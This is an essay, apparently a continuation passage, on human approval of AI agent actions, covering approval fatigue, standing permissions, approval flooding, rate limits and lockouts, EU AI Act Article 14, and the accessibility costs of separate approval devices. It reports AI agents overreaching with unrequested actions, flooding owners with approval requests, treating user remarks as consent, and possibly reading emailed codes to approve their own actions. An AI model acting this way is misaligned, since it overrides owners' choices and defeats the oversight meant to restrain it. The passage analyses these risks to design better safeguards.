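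The two results are closer than they look. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to what an owner faces on an ordinary day. Some of the overreach in Yan's study was also fairly harmless. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have thought it was a good idea.

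For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so actual review is probably less careful than these figures suggest.

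In the same survey, though, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. That suggests it's worth saving people's attention for those requests, provided the prompt makes clear what the action will do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Paying closer attention to such a prompt does little to help.

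### Rules that owners set in advance

A standing permission lets an agent take certain actions without asking each time. It seems a good way to reduce fatigue, because the owner can decide once, calmly, rather than repeatedly while doing something else.

Yan also tested having one group of participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on each action separately.

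The rules themselves let little through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They then approved more of the requests they saw:

| Action the user hadn't asked for | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport | 88% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
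| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |

Setting the rules may have made people feel protected, so they relaxed, but the experiment can't establish that. The two columns compare slightly different groups, because anyone who chose "never" for private information didn't get a request to read messages. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group after the random assignment, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk. Still, people who choose "ask" haven't decided anything yet, so they need to be as attentive later as people who set no rules.

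Other owners delegate too much. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Many users have also allowed the agent to run any Python program, which lets it do almost anything.

A good standing permission is narrow, and the owner can revoke it. AWS recommends excluding high-risk actions from such permissions, or making people confirm them again at regular intervals. Salerno and colleagues add that products shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a settled preference. Someone who has approved ten requests in a row may be happy with all of them, or may have stopped reading them.

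### Floods of requests

Attackers can wear people down with repeated approval requests. In September 2022, an attacker who had the password of a contractor at Uber, the ride-hailing company, repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent an approval prompt to the contractor's phone. According to Uber, the prompts kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

Microsoft and other companies responded to such attacks with number matching. The login screen displays a number that the person has to type into the app on their phone. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't let the attacker in with a reflexive tap. Microsoft made this compulsory for push prompts in its authenticator app in May 2023.

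Number matching works less well for agents. It depends on the person approving being able to see the screen where the request began, but the agent may be the only one using that screen. The owner would then have to get the number from the agent, along with whatever explanation the agent gives. A service could instead ask the owner to type the new cap or the payee's name. That would at least make the owner notice one important fact, though it would quickly become tiresome for small purchases.

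An agent can also produce requests much faster than an attacker at a login page. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven of the runtimes they examined, and none of the seven limited it within a run. In five of them, a single turn by the model created 20 pending approvals.

Their own system, ASU, allows one pending request per session and merges identical retries into it. A session can make at most six calls a minute, and a user can have at most three requests waiting across all sessions. After three refusals, ASU locks the requester out.

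These limits help because each request is another chance for the owner to make a mistake. If the owner wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 such requests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A lockout after three refusals lowers that to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

The benefit is smaller if the owner is less careful. If the owner wrongly approves 20% of requests, an agent limited to three requests still has a 49% chance of getting one through. Kodathala and colleagues got a similar result from a simulated approver who sometimes missed details. Flooding always succeeded with the limits off and 45% to 60% of the time with them on. Those percentages depend on assumptions about how often people miss things, so they aren't estimates for real owners, but they show that a limit on requests can't make up for an inattentive approver.

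Merging has a narrower use because it catches only identical requests. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people refuse either one action or a whole approach. An owner could then answer "no, and stop trying to raise the cap", which would also cover a later request for a slightly different amount.

A lockout may also block good requests from an agent that keeps making bad ones, until its owner steps in. For payments, that is usually the right outcome, because three refusals in a row are a good reason for the owner to find out what the agent is doing.

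### Asking about fewer things

The other way to save attention is to stop requiring approval for low-risk actions. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers who became more likely to approve with each prompt in a session. In their main setting, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when every action required approval and in 62% when none did. When only amounts and new payees required approval, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval.

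The ranking of these policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the figures don't establish that the selective policy is best. They do illustrate the trade-off, since the remaining prompts worked better but the actions without prompts became the easier target.

Somebody therefore has to decide which actions are low-risk. AWS recommends using fixed rules for this instead of a language model that reads the same material as the agent, because hostile text in that material could cause the model to label a dangerous request as harmless.

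Whether an action can be undone is a useful starting point for deciding if it needs a person's approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. Claude classified the actions, often without knowing much about the surrounding system. If the estimate is roughly right, requiring approval for irreversible actions would interrupt people about eight times per thousand actions. The requirement would need to cover leaks as well as deletions and payments, since an owner can't take back a private message once a stranger has read it.

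### Can the agent answer for its owner?

Some owners would rather let the agent handle the approvals too. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". An executive can trust an assistant with a company card, and it isn't obvious why people shouldn't be able to trust software with their own money in the same way. The evidence on attention also supports their view, because an approval gives no protection if the owner doesn't read the request.

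Experienced users of agents tend to approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that good oversight doesn't require approving every action.

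That is reasonable for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but less convincing for a payment that has already gone through or for an agent that works while its owner is asleep.

But people other than the owner also rely on the approval. A bank may need to show that its customer authorized a transfer. A patient or an employer may suffer from a decision that somebody else delegated to an agent. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that owners might delegate approval out of laziness, or so that they can blame the agent afterward. Their strong form of approval is designed to rule out such delegation.

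Much of this dispute comes from confusing two kinds of delegation. An owner can permit purchases of up to $20, which is a decision the service can record and enforce. If the owner instead lets the agent answer the service's questions, the owner has decided only to trust the agent, and the service receives answers that look like the owner's.

Even a well-meaning agent may misjudge what its owner has agreed to. In Anthropic's tests, its automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of Claude going too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

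For a $20 purchase, a standing permission is good enough, and asking for a fingerprint every time would waste the owner's time. In Yan's experiment, about a third of the people asked about every action approved the $25 lounge pass anyway, so a prompt for such a sum offers only modest protection. The permission needs a limit on the total, because one unwanted $20 purchase a day comes to $7,300 a year. The shop needs evidence that the owner allowed purchases of this kind, and limits the owner signed in advance can provide it.

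Letting the agent approve a higher spending cap makes much less sense, because the cap exists to restrain the agent. An owner who is comfortable with the agent spending $50 a day can set the cap at $50. Few owners will need to change it often, so a separate approval adds little work. If an owner wants the agent to choose its own limit, removing the cap would be more honest, because then neither the owner nor the provider would rely on it as a safeguard.

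The case against delegation is strongest for hospital orders, such as a prescription that an agent drafts and a doctor has to approve. The patient bears the risk and hasn't agreed to let the doctor's software decide. The hospital wants a trained person to check the drug and the dose, and it has reason to want evidence that a hurried doctor couldn't produce by having the agent click "approve". Requiring a fingerprint scan for every order provides evidence that the doctor was there, but not that the doctor checked the dose, so the hospital also has to keep the number of orders manageable and give the doctor time to read them.

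### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and medical care. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the setting and how independently the system acts.

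These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates. Article 14 normally wouldn't cover the $20 purchase or the wallet's cap. The hospital's agent might fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

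Article 14 doesn't specify how a person's decision should reach the system, whether the AI may have access to that channel, or what evidence the decision should leave. It also doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

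The article therefore deals more directly with attention than with the channel, while most technical work on approvals does the reverse. Its text doesn't require a separate device, though a provider could argue that oversight isn't effective if the AI can answer for the overseer, and that seems right. Breckenridge and colleagues criticize the Act for requiring oversight without specifying how to prove it, and offer their strong form as one possible kind of evidence.

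### What strict separation costs

A separate approval device can be lost or damaged. With Countersign, the owner then can't approve anything until they enroll another phone. That is an inconvenience for the wallet, but in a hospital it could delay treatment, so another clinician needs to be able to approve urgent orders.

An emailed code would be the easiest backup, but an agent with access to the owner's email could read it and approve its own actions. A second device enrolled in advance, a visit to a branch, or a waiting period like OpenAI's 48 hours is safer. All three are less convenient for the owner, and visiting a branch is hardest for people who live far away or have trouble traveling.

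Some people can't use the device at all. An old Android phone that no longer gets security updates may fail Countersign's checks, and not everyone can afford a hardware wallet. Others may have a suitable phone but share it with family members.

Protections that keep an agent from reading a screen or pressing its buttons can also shut out the screen readers and voice control that disabled people use. Countersign avoids part of this problem because a screen reader can still read its approval screen. But a blind owner relies on the speech, so it has to be as trustworthy as the display. If the agent can alter the speech, the owner may hear a false request even though the text on the screen is accurate.

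The physical step can be an obstacle too. The Ledger Nano X requires its owner to press two buttons, which is difficult for some people with limited use of their hands. Others can't use a fingerprint sensor reliably. Someone who depends on a carer to operate their phone may need to delegate approval to that person, but a fingerprint check on every request is designed to prevent this. A service could enroll the carer openly, with the carer's own key and limits, so its records would identify who approved each action.

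Some customers will still have no usable device that is out of the agent's reach. The wallet provider could keep these customers' cap at $10 and raise it only in person or after a long delay. That would protect their money but give them a less useful wallet than customers with newer phones have.
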